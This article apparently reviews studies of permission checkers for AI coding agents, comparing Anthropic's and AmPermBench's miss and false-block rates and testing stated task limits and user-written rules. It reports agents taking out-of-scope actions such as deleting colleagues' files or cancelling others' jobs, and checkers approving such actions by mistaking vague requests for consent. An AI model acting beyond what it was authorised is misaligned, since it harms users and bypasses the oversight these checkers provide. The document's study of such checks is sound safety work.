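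An agent can arguably exceed its authority by breaking a rule that nobody stated. A colleague asked to delete stale files would probably not delete other people's without checking, and Anthropic's own instructions treat whatever the user didn't specify as unauthorized. A checker that followed those instructions strictly would block both Ana's agent and Ben's. It would miss no unauthorized actions of this kind but block all the legitimate ones, so the two error rates would still add up to 100%. Asking Ana what she meant can do better, because her answer contains new information, provided she reads the question.

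### The errors that remain

Even after the researchers stated the limits, the models missed some out-of-scope actions because they lacked information about the target. For example, a command to cancel a job by number doesn't show who owns the job. In the common procedure, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations even when told that only the user's own jobs were allowed. When they were also given the earlier outputs, which listed the owners, they missed 4%.

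Outputs and details about the targets helped the checker only when the limits were stated. Under the original requests, the overall miss rate was 58% without these additions and 59% with both. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help if nobody has said that colleagues' files are off limits. With the limits stated, the same additions cut misses from 9% to 1%. Anthropic hides outputs from its checker, which improved results in its own tests, but this has a drawback when permission depends on who owns something.

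Other misses were errors of judgement. Codex's checker rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. In nearly all of these approvals, its reasoning mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. The checker weighed harms against benefits, as one would to set a threshold for acting, when it should first have applied a fixed limit on unauthorized actions.

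Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 to 54 of each agent's tasks had ended with an out-of-scope change. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended as the user wanted rose from 25% to 94%.

### How 17% and 54% can both be right

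A miss rate depends on which out-of-scope actions are tested, and these two sets are very different. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and included only actions that somebody noticed. AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets side by side and often leaves out the detail that distinguishes them. A checker that misses 17% of the first kind and 54% of the second would miss about 21% overall if a tenth of out-of-scope actions were of the second kind, and about 36% if half were. Nobody has published the proportion in real use.

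The false-block rates differ even more, at 0.4% in Anthropic's figures and 37% in AmPermBench, because the authorized actions are also different. Most of what a coding agent does, such as running tests, doesn't resemble a deletion, but the authorized actions in AmPermBench are themselves deletions, cancellations and restarts. Anthropic's figures mainly measure how well the checker separates dangerous actions from routine ones, while the AmPermBench figures measure how well it separates a deletion the user wanted from one the user didn't.

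Missing information probably doesn't fully explain Anthropic's 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but accepted something that only resembled consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the checker treated the request as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. The checker had enough evidence to apply its own rule that vague requests don't authorize drastic actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the checker's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

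### Rules that users write

If the missing information is a rule, users can write it down in advance. In Claude Code, they can set a rule that blocks a command, or makes the agent ask first, before the checker sees it. This kind of rule matches the text of the command, so a rule for commands that begin with "git push" doesn't catch the same push written with an extra option between "git" and "push". Users can also write a rule in ordinary prose, such as in the CLAUDE.md file. A prose rule can cover every version of an action, but it depends on the checker to interpret it.

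Many users write rules to avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow everything run through a programming language such as Python, which are nearly as broad, at another 43%. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, so the commands still go to the checker.

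Yan's study included a third group of 35 people who wrote their own policies. Before the simulated day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. This group stopped 40% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 60% for people who had to approve each action and 54% for those with automatic screening. After adjustment for multiple comparisons, only the difference between 40% and 60% was statistically reliable. Recruitment was not fully random, because Yan added participants to the policy group later.

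The policies protected people so little because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left them to decide on each action as it came up. These rules prompted them about 199 out-of-scope actions, and they approved 133, or 67%. That approval rate was much higher than in the other two groups, and it was higher for each of the seven actions. Having written a policy may have made people feel that someone had already vetted the action, but the study can't show this because the groups differed in several ways. The policies did cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11.

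"Ask" was a reasonable choice, given the categories. The day's tasks included paying for a ride to the airport, which "never spend money" would have blocked, and "always allow" would have permitted the lounge pass and the travel insurance too. The sentences that Yang and colleagues added were much more useful because they set the limits of one task. They were also complete and correct, since the researchers derived them from the answer key. Nobody knows how well the checkers would do with limits that ordinary users write, which may be incomplete or wrong.

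Detailed rules work better than short ones, even with the same checker. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) used 2,643 artificial agent actions to test models that return a probability for each rule. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, the eight best models detected 85% to 90% of rule violations but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. Each rule raised few false alarms, but every action had to pass 23 rules. If each rule wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless actions and these errors were independent, the checks would interrupt 44% of harmless actions. The model Jev 1.14 had about that error rate per rule but interrupted 31%, because its errors tended to fall on the same actions.

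Beno then added examples of what each rule did and did not cover, which supplied the boundaries that the short definitions had left out. Jev's detection rate rose from 89% to 98%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 31% to 5%. The gain was similar on new scenarios. Replacing the names of commands in the examples with general descriptions barely changed how much the best models caught, so the models had not simply memorized names. Beno works for a company that makes such a checker. Language models wrote the actions, the labels and the examples. A developer in a hurry is unlikely to write rules as thorough as these.

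Software can also derive a temporary permission from each request, so the user doesn't have to write one. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which this permission can narrow the agent's standing authority but never widen it. If the user asks for a summary of recent records, the agent loses access to the tool for exporting them, even though the organization allows exports in general. This could stop an agent from deleting storage during a routine test task. But the system can't derive a limit that the request doesn't contain, and Zhu and Wang say the main remaining problem is making the derived permission precise.

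It may be better for the agent to ask for the missing limits when it presents its plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Plans may be wrong more often, but the difference also suggests that people read them more carefully. An agent could include a sentence in the plan such as "I will delete only your own files in the test area" and pass the approved version to the checker. Ana would then have to read one sentence before the work began, instead of judging each deletion.
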